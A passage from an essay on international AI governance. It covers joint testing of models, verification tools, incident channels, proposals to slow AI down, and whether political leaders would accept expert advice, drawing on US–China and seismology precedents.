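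Some joint work may also be illegal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a June order that made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. That order would have ruled out a joint test of either model. Experts can avoid most of these problems by starting with verification tools, definitions of incidents, and models whose weights are already public.

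### Can expert institutions keep up?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks doubles roughly every five months, so a two-year negotiation would span almost five doublings. AI experts would be far too late if they took twenty years to prepare, as the seismologists did.

Experts can move much faster when they have a design ready. The US and Chinese governments announced their incident channel about four months after Elmgren and Koh began promoting one, and the seismic stations in Kazakhstan took weeks to set up. Verification tools should become outdated more slowly than tests of dangerous abilities, because new models still need chips and electricity.

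Another answer is to slow AI down, but that would require some of the same institutions. Fudan University notes that Anthropic, in its June report on AI self-improvement, expected little from a pause by one company. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. Experts would therefore have to help build some of these institutions before a slowdown could give them more time.

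### What if leaders do not want the advice?

An advisory committee cannot make a president listen, and Nixon abolished his science advisory committee when its members became inconvenient. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. A year later Scott Bessent dismissed a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

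Experts could help assess at least part of Bessent's reason. They can't say whether Xi would agree to a pause, but a joint trial would give some idea of whether anyone could detect a violation by him.

Congress could also be a patron, as it was during the dispute over missile defence. It had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it cut the office's funding in 1995, and the Democrats who take control in January 2027 could try to revive the office. Cohen expects Trump to veto any AI regulation Congress passes, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans would support a safety law.

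The White House has also accepted one form of outside scrutiny. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but no foreign body gets power over them. Public funding for verification research would fit the same preference for avoiding foreign control, and it would give even a president who distrusts treaties a better way to find out what China is doing.
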